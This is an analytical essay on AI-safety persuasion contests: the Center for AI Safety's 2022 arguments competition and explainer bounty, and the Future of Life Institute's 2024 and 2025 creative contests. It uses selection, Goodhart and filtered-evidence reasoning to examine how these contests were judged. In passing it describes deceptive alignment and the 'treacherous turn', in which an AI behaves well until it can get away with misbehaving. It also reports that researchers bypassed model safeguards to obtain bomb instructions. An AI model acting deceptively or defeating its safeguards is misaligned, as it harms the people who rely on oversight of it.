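In 2022, volunteers selected entries before the fact checking. To imitate that, suppose volunteers choose entries on appeal alone and checkers then reject the least sound fifth of those entries. With a correlation of 0.2, the winners' average soundness roughly doubles, to about +0.7 SD. With a correlation of −0.3, it rises from −0.53 to about −0.2 SD, so the winners are still less sound than the average entry. Real checkers would probably achieve less, since misleading analogies are hard to check.

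A further problem arises when people pick from the finished collection. Suppose that judges weigh appeal and soundness equally and that the two are unrelated among the entries. Among the winners, they will still have a strong negative correlation of about −0.7, because an entry that is mediocre on one can win only if it is very strong on the other. A speechwriter who searches the collection for the punchiest line will therefore tend to find one with weaker reasoning than the rest. The Center for AI Safety intended people to use the collection as a source of points for other work, so this second round of selection was part of the plan, and no judge would supervise it.

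The model compares winners with the average entry, but a winner well above the average of a poor field may still be weak. It also assumes that judges assess soundness accurately. It uses one correlation between persuasiveness and soundness for every audience, though machine-learning researchers would probably notice a technical error that a minister would miss. Nobody measured this correlation among the 2022 entries, although researchers have since tested experimentally whether accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises.

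### What happens once entrants know what pays

The model also treats the entries as fixed, but real entrants read the rules before they write and can tailor their entries to them. This can lead to the Goodhart effect, in which a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

In ordinary conversation, an argument's appeal may be a fair sign of its soundness, since people who understand a subject well can often explain it well. Paying for appeal gives people a reason to increase it in ways that don't make the argument sounder, such as removing a caveat or choosing a more frightening image. One commenter recommended that every argument for AI safety include pictures from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, saying that no other demonstration had the same "visceral power". The pictures were decent evidence that AI was improving fast, but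 not that people would lose control of it, and they would make a bad argument more gripping as easily as a good one.

As entrants learn such tricks, the correlation between appeal and soundness falls. In the illustration, a drop from 0.2 to −0.3 lowers the winners' soundness by 0.88 SD when judges look only at appeal, but by 0.32 SD when they weigh both equally. A contest that starts with a positive correlation may therefore lose it, and judging soundness as well as appeal gives some protection.

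Stuart Russell warned, in a passage one entrant quoted, that a machine may sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Similarly, a contest that rewards only appeal gives entrants no incentive to include qualifications or supply missing premises. The effect was probably modest in 2022, because the average prize was about $250, many entries took minutes to write, and a lot of them were quotations that people already knew. At least one entrant also made their point less frightening than it could have been, by telling readers that crowd forecasts put the chance of extinction at only about 2.5%.

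### Methods that work for either side

The correlation also depends on the method of persuasion. In the 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about reasoning, distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric ways of winning a dispute. Symmetric methods, such as violence and rhetoric, work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least under good conditions, because people who are right can usually find better evidence and stronger reasoning.

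One rough way to apply this to a slogan is to change its subject and see whether it still works. One entrant submitted a series of lines on the same pattern, including "A meteor doesn't need to warn us before it destroys us. Neither does AI." The line works just as well with vaccines or mobile-phone masts in place of AI. The paperclip argument from the same competition does not work with those substitutions, because it depends on an AI having a goal that it cannot achieve once someone switches it off.

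A commenter in the LessWrong thread unintentionally gave an even clearer example. They recalled a documentary that a Christian activist group made during the satanic panic, a wave of unfounded allegations of ritual abuse that spread through the United States in the 1980s. An expert in the film told viewers that they might not believe in the occult, but that some people did and would do bad things because of it. The line supported a false claim, but the commenter admired it for being simple and effective and for helping viewers suspend their disbelief.

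Some people in the thread were more optimistic. One suggested that if AI really is dangerous, the better arguments should support that conclusion. This is Alexander's asymmetry, and it requires an audience that compares arguments, which people can't do when they hear one sentence in a corridor. Brevity may even help the other side. One entrant complained that, as with climate change, anyone can easily invent a slogan that makes AI risk sound ridiculous.

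In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Alexander also explains that he no longer tries to evaluate clever arguments for radical views of ancient history. He will agree that such an argument makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind at all. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. A cautious minister may well treat a brilliant one-liner about AI the same way. If so, the money spent on making it convincing is wasted, but a source or a fact that her staff can check might still persuade her.

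### Eighty plausible arguments

Filtered evidence is evidence that somebody passes on only if it favours one side. In his 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*, the AI theorist and LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described how such evidence is produced. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers his services to whichever owner will pay more. The owner of box B wins, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with reasons. However skilfully he argues, his conclusion depends on who paid him and not on where the diamond is. The 2022 competition also started with a conclusion and asked entrants to argue for it.

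In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considered what a listener should make of the arguer's reasons, given that they may all be true. His example is a coin that lands either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right conclusion about the coin depends on how that person decided which flips to report.

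| How the person chose what to report | Odds after the report |
|---|---|
| Planned to report those three flips whatever they showed | 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads |
| Reported every head and left out every tail | 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails |
| Picks out three heads whenever there are at least three | About 1.4 to 1 that the coin favours heads |

The first two rules are Yudkowsky's. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Three heads alone therefore give odds of 8 to 1 that it favours heads, but including the seven unmentioned tails makes the odds 16 to 1 that it favours tails. The last rule, added here, is closer to a contest. A coin that favours heads will produce at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, but a coin that favours tails will do so 70% of the time, so the report is only weak evidence that the coin favours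 heads.

With more flips, the audience learns nothing about the coin from the heads it is shown. Even the coin that favours tails will produce about 267 heads in 800 flips, so someone who wants to display 80 heads can practically always do so, whichever coin it is. In the same way, if 800 entries would yield 80 plausible arguments for AI existential risk whether or not the risk is real, the existence of those 80 arguments is not evidence about the risk.

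Filtering changes what readers can infer from the number of arguments, but it doesn't make any single argument worse. If a reader has checked an argument's premises and can follow it to its conclusion, it doesn't matter who paid for it or how many others failed, just as a correct proof remains correct when a hired mathematician writes it. Filtering does harm when readers can't check the arguments and rely instead on their impression of how much can be said for one side.

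One LessWrong user has also argued, in response to Yudkowsky, that a clever arguer can't make a convincing case for just any false claim, so a convincing case is some evidence. This seems right for many subjects. A $20,000 contest for arguments that the Moon is made of cheese would not get 80 plausible ones out of 800 entries. But a convincing case is weaker evidence in fields where false claims easily attract plausible arguments. Suppose a contest would produce 80 plausible arguments 99% of the time if its claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Its success should then raise the odds of the claim by a factor of only 1.1. Claims about technology that doesn't exist yet are probably closer to this case than to the Moon example, because few facts are available to rule arguments out. Running the same contest for the opposite conclusion would give some idea of how easy it is to find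 plausible arguments for a false claim in this field, and commenters did suggest prizes for the other side.

### Readers who know about the filter

The second row of the coin table shows that filtering doesn't have to mislead anyone. A listener who knows that the person reports every head and no tails can work out that the seven unreported flips were tails, and so reaches the same conclusion as someone who watched all ten.

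The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this can happen even when nobody announces the rule. He considered a seller who can prove how good a product is and can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, a market might have equal numbers of used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, whose owners can prove their value at no cost. If every owner kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, $3,000, so owners of $4,000 and $5,000 cars would do better to show their proof. The cars left without proof would be worth $2,000 on average, so owners of $3,000 cars would show theirs too. That would lower the average to $1,500, and owners of $2,000 cars would follow. Only the $1,000 cars would be left, so buyers would be right to assume that a car without proof is worth $1,000.

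Buyers are protected because they assume the worst about anything the seller could have proved but did not. A reader could treat a collection of arguments the same way. If the most serious observed failure in it is a program that paused a game of Tetris, such a reader will conclude that the organisers had nothing worse to report.

For this to work, readers need to know that someone selected the arguments, which side the selection favored, and roughly what the selectors had to choose from. They also need claims that can be proved, as the value of a car can be. People who read the 2022 threads had most of this information, because the brief and many of the losing entries were on the same page. A minister who hears one of the lines in a briefing has none of it, and may assume an adviser happened to think of the line when it actually beat hundreds of others. Jurors are better off because they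 know that a lawyer speaks for a client, and they discount the lawyer's arguments accordingly.

One commenter suggested that people would mind the contest less if they thought of it as practice in a "dark art". Another agreed that it would help if everyone saw it that way, but added that the organisers evidently didn't. Entrants had to cite sources for factual claims, which helps readers check them, but the rules didn't cover whether to tell later audiences how the organisers had chosen an argument.

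### Trust, habits and silence

Some of the possible harm would take longer to appear. An official who repeats a striking line in public and then hears an expert refute it may discount the next warning, even a better one. This effect is called idea inoculation. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Focusing on bad criticism is dangerous to your epistemics* wondered whether it explained part of the backlash against AI safety, with people hearing a third-hand snippet of the argument or seeing unrealistic fiction and later being reluctant to engage with careful work. This was a guess, and it doesn't clearly count against contests, because snippets circulate whether or not anyone pays for them, and a contest that replaced the worst ones with better ones would reduce the problem.

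The critic who objected to the comparison with other movements was thinking about the people doing the persuading. They could imagine the community coming to rely mainly on strategies like this one, with harmful side effects. They also pointed out that a contest to make the forums' own members expect doom sooner would have been received very differently. But this contest reached those members too, because entrants posted their arguments as comments on the forums where members discuss whether the arguments are right. Members were therefore the first to read hundreds of one-sided points. Some of those who didn't make the allowance that the coin example requires may have become more confident without learning anything new, but nobody checked whether this happened.

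Saying nothing can mislead people too. Woodside and colleagues hoped that more public discussion would shift the Overton window, the range of ideas people can raise without seeming extreme, so that AI risk would get more serious consideration. Milgrom's reasoning partly supports their case. If officials know that specialists could speak up, and the specialists stay silent because every short statement is incomplete, officials may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to report. Officials and the public would also still hear from AI companies, which choose what to publicise about their products, and from film-makers, who choose plots that sell tickets, so they would get filtered evidence with or without a contest.

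This is a good reason to communicate, and Wentworth never denied it. It is a weaker reason to reward whatever convinces people most, because an explanation breaks the silence as well as a slogan does. The Center for AI Safety's second contest was closer to what he had suggested, since it paid for explainers. His comment may not have influenced that choice, because the organisers had already promised a contest for longer work in the announcement he criticised.

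## What became of the 2022 arguments and the explainers that followed?

The second contest was one of several things the organisers had promised in April 2022. The table compares those plans with what the Center for AI Safety later made public. The last row is a promise an organiser made about the second contest in late 2022. "Not known" means the Center does not seem to have published anything about the work, though it may have done the work privately.

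| Plan | What became public | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the best arguments in a public collection | A spreadsheet of about 80, released on 4 August 2022 | Yes |
| Test arguments on each of the three audiences | No results | Not known |
| Turn the top entries into executive summaries | No summary whose authors credit the collection | Not known |
| Use the arguments in outreach projects | Plenty of outreach, but no project that the Center traced to the collection | Not known |
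| Open a second contest in about a month | A bounty for explainers, about 100 days after the first announcement | Yes, but late |
| Report the second contest's results in January 2023 | No results | Some prizes awarded, according to an organiser; probably no report |

The missing audience tests matter most because the judges had chosen the winners without them. The organisers had said they would use the arguments "after some experimentation with target audiences", but the spreadsheet came out without feedback from any of the three groups. The Center for AI Safety did ask people to consider getting in touch before using the arguments in public outreach, warning that outreach carries risks and that speakers need to know their audience.

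An EA Forum commenter showed the collection to somebody and reported that it didn't work very well by itself. They suspected that the arguments looked good to people who already knew the ideas but did less well "in the field". One trial on one person proves little, and this one was a bit unfair, since the Center had compiled the points for speakers and writers to draw on, not as an introduction. Still, the suspicion is reasonable, because someone who knows why a machine's goals might conflict with people's will supply that step without noticing it is missing. The commenter wanted somebody to pick out the ten best points for future articles and talks.

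The executive summaries are harder to trace. An *AI Safety Executive Summary* posted on the EA Forum in September 2022 linked to the bounty announcement. It may have been an entry, but the link does not show that its author used any of the 80 arguments.

### A bounty for explainers

From 4 August to 31 December 2022, the Center offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explainers, each about eight times the average prize in the first competition. Entrants could assume that readers knew some deep learning and mathematics, but not that they had read anything about AI safety. Woodside and colleagues set no length limit, though they expected most winning pieces to take less than 30 minutes to read, watch or hear. Their examples of good public material included a 2014 executive summary and the YouTube channel of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. They also offered nominal prizes for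 pointing out good existing work they had missed.

They suggested eight topics, most of which were specific ways AI could go wrong. These included deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because that helps it pursue some other goal later; value lock-in, in which powerful AI makes one set of values very hard to change; and the "enfeeblement problem", in which people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer manage without them. A writer on one of these topics has to describe a mechanism, so readers can judge whether each step is likely. One forum reader planned to write about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, because popular introductions tended to skip it. That would help explain how goals could conflict, a step the gorilla comparison leaves out.

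The Center said it would not pay for work it believed to be "false or misleading". It also said it did not expect to agree with every claim in the winning pieces, and noted that its own examples contradicted one another. These terms were clearer than the first competition's promise to reward effectiveness and soundness, because writers could see that they would not be disqualified for disagreeing with the organisers. But the Center kept full discretion over the awards. When a reader asked what it took to win, an organiser described the standard as "roughly, material that we would actually be interested in using for outreach". An accurate explainer that left most newcomers doubtful about the risk would satisfy the rule against misleading work, but an organisation trying to raise concern might not want to hand it out.

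The Center judged entries as they came in, so it could compare each one with a fixed standard instead of ranking them all at the end. This suits long and very different pieces, because a judge would struggle to say whether a video on value lock-in is better than an essay on power-seeking. It also meant that the money might already be spent by the time a good entry arrived in December, though the organisers promised to announce if it ran out.

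Some readers still treated the bounty as a persuasion contest. One advised entrants to take notes on all the recommended works, then look for a framing that would get through to influential people "with the maximum success rate", rather than cram in as many logical statements as possible. The organiser who replied did not object to this, but said the Center did not want rephrasings of single existing works. The same reader also suggested trying drafts on test readers, which was good advice for an explainer too and a cheap version of the audience tests planned for the first competition.

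One commenter estimated that an outstanding piece might take more than 100 hours, so even a winner would earn less than $20 an hour. The commenter thought a few excellent pieces would probably do most of the good, and wanted larger prizes to attract them. Another asked where the work would appear, since a news article, a think-tank report and a PDF attached to an email need different writing. The organisers said they might help publish certain pieces or put them on the Center's website, but they guaranteed nothing, so authors had to find their own readers. Many people who heard about the bounty would have heard about it on the two forums, whose members least needed an introduction to AI risk.

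### What the collapse of FTX changed

The FTX Future Fund, part of the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, funded the bounty and supported the first competition. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), the fund's team resigned on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and said the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments to grantees. Some grantees tried to repay what they had received before anyone could order them to.

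The Center had chosen the winners of the first competition long before the collapse, so the collapse could not have affected its choices. It might help explain why no audience tests or executive summaries appeared afterwards, but the organisers never gave it as a reason, and they had already had three months to produce them since publishing the spreadsheet.

The bounty survived a change of funder. When a reader asked whether it was still running, an organiser replied on LessWrong that it was "now funded by a different source", which they did not name. The organiser added that the Center had been awarding prizes throughout and would post an update with the results in January. The terms on LessWrong still exclude FTX employees and protect FTX from liability, while those on the EA Forum name the Center instead of FTX in both places. The organisers may have corrected one copy and forgotten the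 other.

The FTX collapse ended a contest at least five times the size of the bounty, while the bounty itself only changed funders. The Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* sought ideas for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to measure AI systems. The organisers announced it in late October 2022, only weeks before the bankruptcy, and offered at least $100,000 in total, and up to $500,000 if the submissions were good enough. Oliver Z, almost certainly Oliver Zhang, one of the three people who had announced the bounty, was referring to the benchmark contest when he wrote that "due to the FTX Collapse, the competition was no longer funded". He also wrote the EA Forum comment confirming that the bounty was continuing.

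The winners of the January update, and what they wrote, are not publicly known. Somebody later asked under the LessWrong announcement whether the results were out, and apparently got no answer. The Center does not seem to have published a list of winners anywhere else. The rules did not require it to, since winners were to hear by email or private message. The organiser's comment implies that at least two people received $2,000, and the original budget allowed for ten.

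The bounty is harder to check than the competition it followed because there is no public list of the pieces it paid for. Anyone can search the first contest's spreadsheet for misleading entries that the fact checkers let through, but only the Center can check whether the pieces that won the bounty followed its rule against false or misleading work. The missing list also deprived authors of publicity, which could have been worth more to some of them than the money.

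The organiser of a smaller contest, the spring 2022 distillation contest for students, posted results and a recap by late summer. Around September, Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about reasoning and the long-term future, announced a contest for scripts. Because the channel already had viewers, it could give a winning script an audience, which the bounty could not promise its entrants.

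### The explainers people wrote

The Center accepted LessWrong and EA Forum posts filed under a tag, as well as work published elsewhere. LessWrong's page for the tag, *AI Safety Public Materials*, lists 15 posts from the bounty period besides the announcement. About half are explainers, and the others include requests for reading lists, a link to a Vox article and a podcast appearance. About eight explainers would be few for ten prizes, but entries could also come through the EA Forum or the submission form.

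Anyone could use the tag, and people have applied it to work from 2014 to 2025, so it doesn't show which posts won or were even entered. The four posts below appeared during the bounty and fit its description, but none is confirmed to have won. The points are a tally of forum members' votes.

| Explainer | Posted in 2022 | Reading time | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Risk Intro 1: Advanced AI Might Be Very Bad* | 11 September | 30 minutes | 46 | 13 |
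| *AI Risk Intro 2: Solving The Problem* | 22 September | 27 minutes | 22 | 0 |
| *Distribution Shifts and The Importance of AI Safety* | 29 September | 12 minutes | 17 | 2 |
| *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* | 9 October | 20 minutes | 21 | 0 |

The two-part introduction takes nearly an hour to read, which is twice what the organisers expected of a typical winner if it counted as a single entry. Unlike a 25-word slogan, it has room to state an objection and answer it, but that is a lot of reading for a newcomer who has no particular reason to care. The second part got less than half the points of the first and no comments. Series often lose readers this way, and it matters here because someone who stops after part one has read about the danger but not about what people might do about it.

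*Distribution Shifts*, by Leon Lang, is named after a standard idea in machine learning. A distribution shift occurs when a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians in daylight may miss them at night. This matters for AI risk because developers can observe a system only in the situations they test, and a much more capable system may later face ones that nobody tested. Machine-learning researchers already accept the first half of this argument from their own work, so it is a better starting point for them than an analogy with gorillas, though a politician would need more introduction to it.

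Karl von Wendt posted *Uncontrollable AI* and a three-minute piece, *Let's talk about uncontrollable AI*, on the same day. The short piece drew six comments and 15 points, while the long one drew no comments and 21 points. These numbers are too small to show much, but they are consistent with the guess that people are more likely to discuss posts they can finish.

The votes come from members of a forum where AI risk is a familiar subject, so they can't show whether an explainer worked for its intended readers. A piece that defines every term may bore an expert voter but suit a civil servant. None of the four authors had an obvious way to measure this effect on intended readers. The Center has not published view counts or findings on what newcomers understood.

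It is also unclear how much of this writing the bounty caused. About three posts a month received the tag while the bounty was open, and more than four a month did in 2023, after it had closed. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the attention that followed gave people many new reasons to write introductions, so the comparison doesn't show that the bounty had no effect. But a steady supply of public explanations evidently did not depend on it.

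### Traces in the Center's later work

In May 2023 the Center published the text it is best known for, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks to society as a whole such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was 22 words long, short enough to have qualified as a one-liner in the 2022 contest.

The 2022 threads contain many similar comparisons. One entrant grouped AI with nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, and another likened safety research to buying vaccines before a plague and signing peace treaties before a world war. But people who write about existential risk had been comparing these dangers for years. Toby Ord discusses all three in *The Precipice* (2020), which an entrant quoted in the competition. The 2023 sentence could easily have been written without reference to the spreadsheet, and the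 Center has not said that it used the entries.

The sentence also differed from most of the competition entries in giving no reason to believe that AI could cause extinction. Its force came from its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Volunteers in 2022 could not have obtained those signatures by polishing the wording. Several entrants had already relied on expert opinion, but they had to quote individuals or old surveys, whereas the Center obtained a new joint statement.

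The Center for AI Safety regarded the 2023 statement on extinction risk as a great success. In *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing its year, the Center wrote that the statement had put extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window". It cited coverage in major newspapers, a response from the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and a major speech in which the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full. These reactions are good evidence that senior politicians heard the message, but weaker evidence that the statement caused the wider change, which had already begun. *The Overton Window widens*, a LessWrong post collecting examples of AI risk in the media, appeared in March 2023, two months before the statement. The Center also quoted the White House press secretary, who replied in general terms about seizing AI's opportunities and mitigating its risks, which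 an official could say without taking extinction seriously.

Woodside and colleagues had hoped the bounty would help shift the Overton window. The newsletter, a review of 2023, does not mention the bounty or the arguments competition, though there was no strong reason to include work from the year before. The Center's own people produced most of the public communication it describes, including newsletters with more than 7,500 subscribers, newspaper articles and a textbook.

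The Center for AI Safety kept running contests for technical work. In 2023 it helped host one on detecting hidden faults in AI systems, which drew more than 125 teams. It later ran SafeBench, a contest for safety benchmarks that covered the same four research areas as an earlier contest ended by FTX's collapse. *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that SafeBench had awarded $250,000 to eight of nearly 100 submissions, with money from Schmidt Sciences. Prizes for detecting faults are easier to run well than prizes for explanations, because the organisers can hide some faults and count how many each team finds. Benchmarks need more judgement, but the SafeBench judges at least had published criteria to follow, such as how easily others could evaluate the measurements.

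*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a long paper for general readers by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, is the other obvious place to look for the 2022 material. It covers several of the bounty's suggested topics, including weapons, deception and power-seeking. The three writers' earlier work explains this overlap more simply than borrowing from entrants does. Hendrycks and Mazeika had discussed the same hazards in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* before the bounty opened, and Woodside helped write the bounty announcement. The ideas probably passed from the organisers to the contest as much as the other way. Showing that an entry influenced the paper would require an acknowledgement, or distinctive wording that appeared in the competition first.

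By the end of 2023, the Center also had better evidence for some of the entrants' claims. The entry that set out the whole argument for loss of control had cited only the difficulty of making language models safe. A year later, the Center's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2 and got the models to produce instructions for building a bomb. This example is far more concrete, but it only shows that users can defeat a developer's restrictions. It does not show that a model will resist its developers on its own. Another entrant had warned of systems that know what people want, pursue their own goals anyway and deceive people about it. The Center's 2023 survey of AI deception collected observed cases of systems misleading people. Those cases support the concern about deception but do not establish that the systems had hidden goals. Anyone using the 2022 entries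 as first written would have neither set of examples to offer a sceptical researcher.

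## How did later contests for films, games and stories choose their winners, and who saw the work?

The people who wrote explainers for the Center for AI Safety in 2022 had to find their own readers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did more to reach an audience in its 2024 and 2025 contests, by encouraging formats that people watch or play in their free time and by promoting the winners. But a film's actors, music and jokes can keep viewers from noticing a weak step in its argument.

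Other people ran smaller contests of this kind. One for short fables about AI received between 33 and 40 entries in about two months, according to *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*. FLI's contests drew several times as many.

### Three criteria and nine judges

*Superintelligence Imagined* ran from 31 May to 31 August 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked entrants to help an audience of their choice answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" It received more than 180 entries. FLI had planned to award five prizes of $10,000 each, but it liked one short film, *Writing Doom*, so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000, bringing the total to $70,000.

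Nine judges scored the entries on three criteria. The most important was how effectively an entry conveyed the risks, and FLI warned that entries weak on this were very unlikely to succeed. The second was scientific accuracy and plausibility, which meant that an entry agreed with what researchers know about AI or described events that could happen. The third was accessibility and portability, which meant that many people could enjoy the work in many settings, and FLI called this criterion a bonus.

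Entrants therefore knew, unlike those in 2022, that effectiveness outranked accuracy, but they still didn't know by how much. FLI wanted accuracy because it thought an unrealistic work was unlikely to make an audience take the issue seriously. This makes accuracy a means of persuasion, and it gives film-makers a reason to fix only the mistakes that viewers will notice. The intended audience was the general public, who would miss many mistakes.

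In other ways the brief was better than the one from 2022. FLI's reading list included arguments against the risk, taken from a blog post by the scientist Michael Nielsen. FLI suggested that entrants address some of them because their audience might be sceptical. Entrants who followed this advice would at least have encountered the objections, but they were meant to answer them, and a film that ended by agreeing with the sceptics would have done badly on the first criterion. FLI also advised entrants to test a prototype on their intended audience, whereas the 2022 organisers had left such tests until after the judging.

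FLI described its judges as leaders in the science and communication of AI risks, but communication was much better represented. The panel included FLI's own communications director, a brand strategist, a partner in a strategic communications firm, the head of compliance for Google's hardware division, and two people who taught AI governance for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. None of the nine biographies mentions technical research on AI safety. The judges were probably very good at telling whether a newcomer would keep watching, but less able to catch a subtle mistake about how AI systems learn. The rules describe no separate fact check like the one in 2022.

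### What the judges praised

FLI published two judges' comments on each of the six winners and seven honourable mentions. The table counts a comment under accuracy if it mentions whether the work is correct, plausible or backed by sources, and under appeal if it mentions engagement, length, accessibility or production quality. A comment can count under both.

| Works | Comments | Accuracy | Appeal |
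|---|---|---|---|
| Six prize-winners | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Seven honourable mentions | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 26 | 8 | 25 |

Two more comments are borderline. One judge called the effects in a set of imaginary magazine covers "well thought out", and another said a video explained the risks "in a reasonable way". Counting them would raise the accuracy total to ten.

Only one of the eight comments on accuracy is mainly a complaint. In it, Justin Liang, the compliance head, wrote that the scores in *Ctrl+Cmd*, a management game, seemed to link AI projects to social benefits in faulty ways, and that he couldn't tell what caused what. At least five comments say or imply that a work was too long.

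Four of the five comments by the two BlueDot teachers, Alexis Harrell and Elise Racine, mention accuracy. The other seven judges wrote 21 comments and mentioned it four times. The numbers are tiny, but attention to accuracy seems to depend a good deal on who is on the panel.

The comments show which qualities the judges and FLI thought worth mentioning in public. Neither comment on *Writing Doom* mentions accuracy. The count can't show how the judges scored the entries, because FLI chose which comments to publish, shortened many of them, and did not release the scores. A judge who found nothing wrong with a work's science may not have mentioned it, and inaccurate entries may have dropped out before this stage.

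### How one film-maker checked her facts

In *Writing Doom*, the writers of a television series have to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning thinks it would be impossible to defeat, while the head writer thinks defeating it would be too easy. The others ask questions viewers might ask, such as why nobody just turns it off.

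Suzy Shepherd, who wrote and directed *Writing Doom*, described her process in an interview that FLI released on 8 November 2024, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"*. She had read a well-known book on superintelligence in 2018 and thought she understood the subject. But when she gave one character the line about turning the machine off, she couldn't write the reply. Whenever this happened, she read more. To write the dialogue, she had to supply steps in the argument that many of the 2022 one-liners had skipped.

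A friend who researches AI safety reviewed the first draft carefully and approved it with some changes. About a week before filming, Shepherd showed the script to a second reader, who told her it had missed the main point, the treacherous turn, and that without it the rest was interesting but not worrying. The treacherous turn is the idea that an AI might behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. Shepherd added a speech comparing humanity to a small child who inherits a billion-dollar company. The child has to choose an adult to run it, and a dishonest candidate will behave just as well at the interview as an honest one.

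The second reader also doubted several things the first had liked. One was a sentence about why FLI worried about AI, which Shepherd had copied from the contest's web page. She kept it, reasoning that the reader could take the matter up with FLI. That was sensible for someone hoping to win, and it shows how a sponsor's wording can get into a work despite an expert's objection. The readers' disagreement also makes it hard to say how accurate the script is, since a single fact checker's verdict would have depended on who was chosen.

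Some of the inaccuracies were deliberate. One reader objected to a line about ChatGPT wanting to be helpful, because it credits a program with a desire. Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that the reader's more precise wording made the characters sound like a philosophy paper, so she gave up a little accuracy for natural speech and jokes. That seems fair for a character who isn't the expert, though newcomers may remember the line better than they remember who said it.

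The film's comparison with chess is more careful. Someone who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing but can't say which moves will beat them, because anyone who could predict the moves could play as well as the program. This is a reply to people who refuse to worry until somebody describes exactly how an AI would win. It doesn't show that an AI would oppose humanity. That depends on the treacherous turn or something like it, so the second reader was right to insist on it.

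The judges liked the film's range of perspectives. Shepherd had chosen characters of different ages and interests so that each part of the audience could identify with somebody. One character loves music and has already wondered why people value something with no obvious use for survival, which helps him see that a machine's values could be equally arbitrary. But none of the characters is a machine-learning expert who thinks the danger is exaggerated. When the interviewer suggested adding one, Shepherd replied that space was limited and that plenty of people were already saying everything would be fine. She also said viewers might come away agreeing with the sceptic, which she called intellectually honest in some ways.

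She was uneasy about this. She believed what she was saying, but fiction with a message still felt to her like propaganda, because she knew she could have made another film about how AI risk doesn't matter. Scott Alexander makes the same complaint about symmetric methods, and she had just used one successfully. The interviewer replied that in this case good arguments supported the fiction. That may be so, but viewers can't tell from how well the film works.

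### What the money made possible

Shepherd might never have made *Writing Doom* without the contest. She had not made a fiction film for seven years, and had seen other people's short films get 12 views on YouTube. Because of the contest, she was confident that somebody wanted the work, so she put in her own money in the hope of a prize. The most she could win then was $10,000, since FLI added the grand prize only after seeing her film. A commenter later guessed that she had spent less than $20,000, not counting her time. If she spent close to that, she could have won an ordinary prize and still lost money.

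Another $10,000 winner was *How AI threatens humanity*, for which the maker of the YouTube channel Dr Waku interviewed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He told the Future of Life Institute that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. This is his own guess, but it is plausible, because a contest gives a busy scientist a reason to appear on a channel he may never have heard of.

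Bengio and his interviewer cover misuse of AI, systems whose goals differ from what people want, and loss of control. Racine called the video scientifically accurate. Unlike the one-liners that quoted famous scientists, an interview lets the expert give his reasons and viewers weigh them. It still presents only one expert, and others of similar standing think he is wrong. Another judge, Eddy Altmann, praised the detail but thought a series of short videos would probably be much more effective. However, shortening the interview that way would tend to remove Bengio's reasons first.

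Karl von Wendt, who had posted two explainers about uncontrollable AI during the 2022 bounty, won $10,000 for a story, *The Great Plan*. In it, a president announces a plan that delights the public, and the people who have to carry it out begin to wonder why it needs so many new data centres and why nobody may ask. Harrell liked that viewers never learn what the plan is. This makes for a better story and illustrates that people may be unable to follow a superintelligent system's decisions. But it leaves out how control gets lost, which von Wendt could set out step by step in an explainer. *ZARA MARS*, a graphic novel that also won, came with a discussion guide for schools and colleges. With a guide, a teacher can stop and ask whether an episode is likely, which few people would do alone.

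### Faithfulness to an essay

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed its brief and asked for work based on Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. It launched the contest on 3 September, took entries in November and announced the results in December. It received more than 300 entries. FLI's newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reported 24 prizes worth over $100,000 in total.

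| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Nine, eight of them from outside FLI | Aguirre and FLI colleagues |
| Main criterion | Conveying the risks effectively | Engaging with the essay and serving the contest's goals |
| Other criteria | Scientific accuracy and plausibility; accessibility | Creative execution; accessibility |
| Length | No limit | 20 minutes at most |
| Use of AI | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed, with a rating from 0 to 10 |

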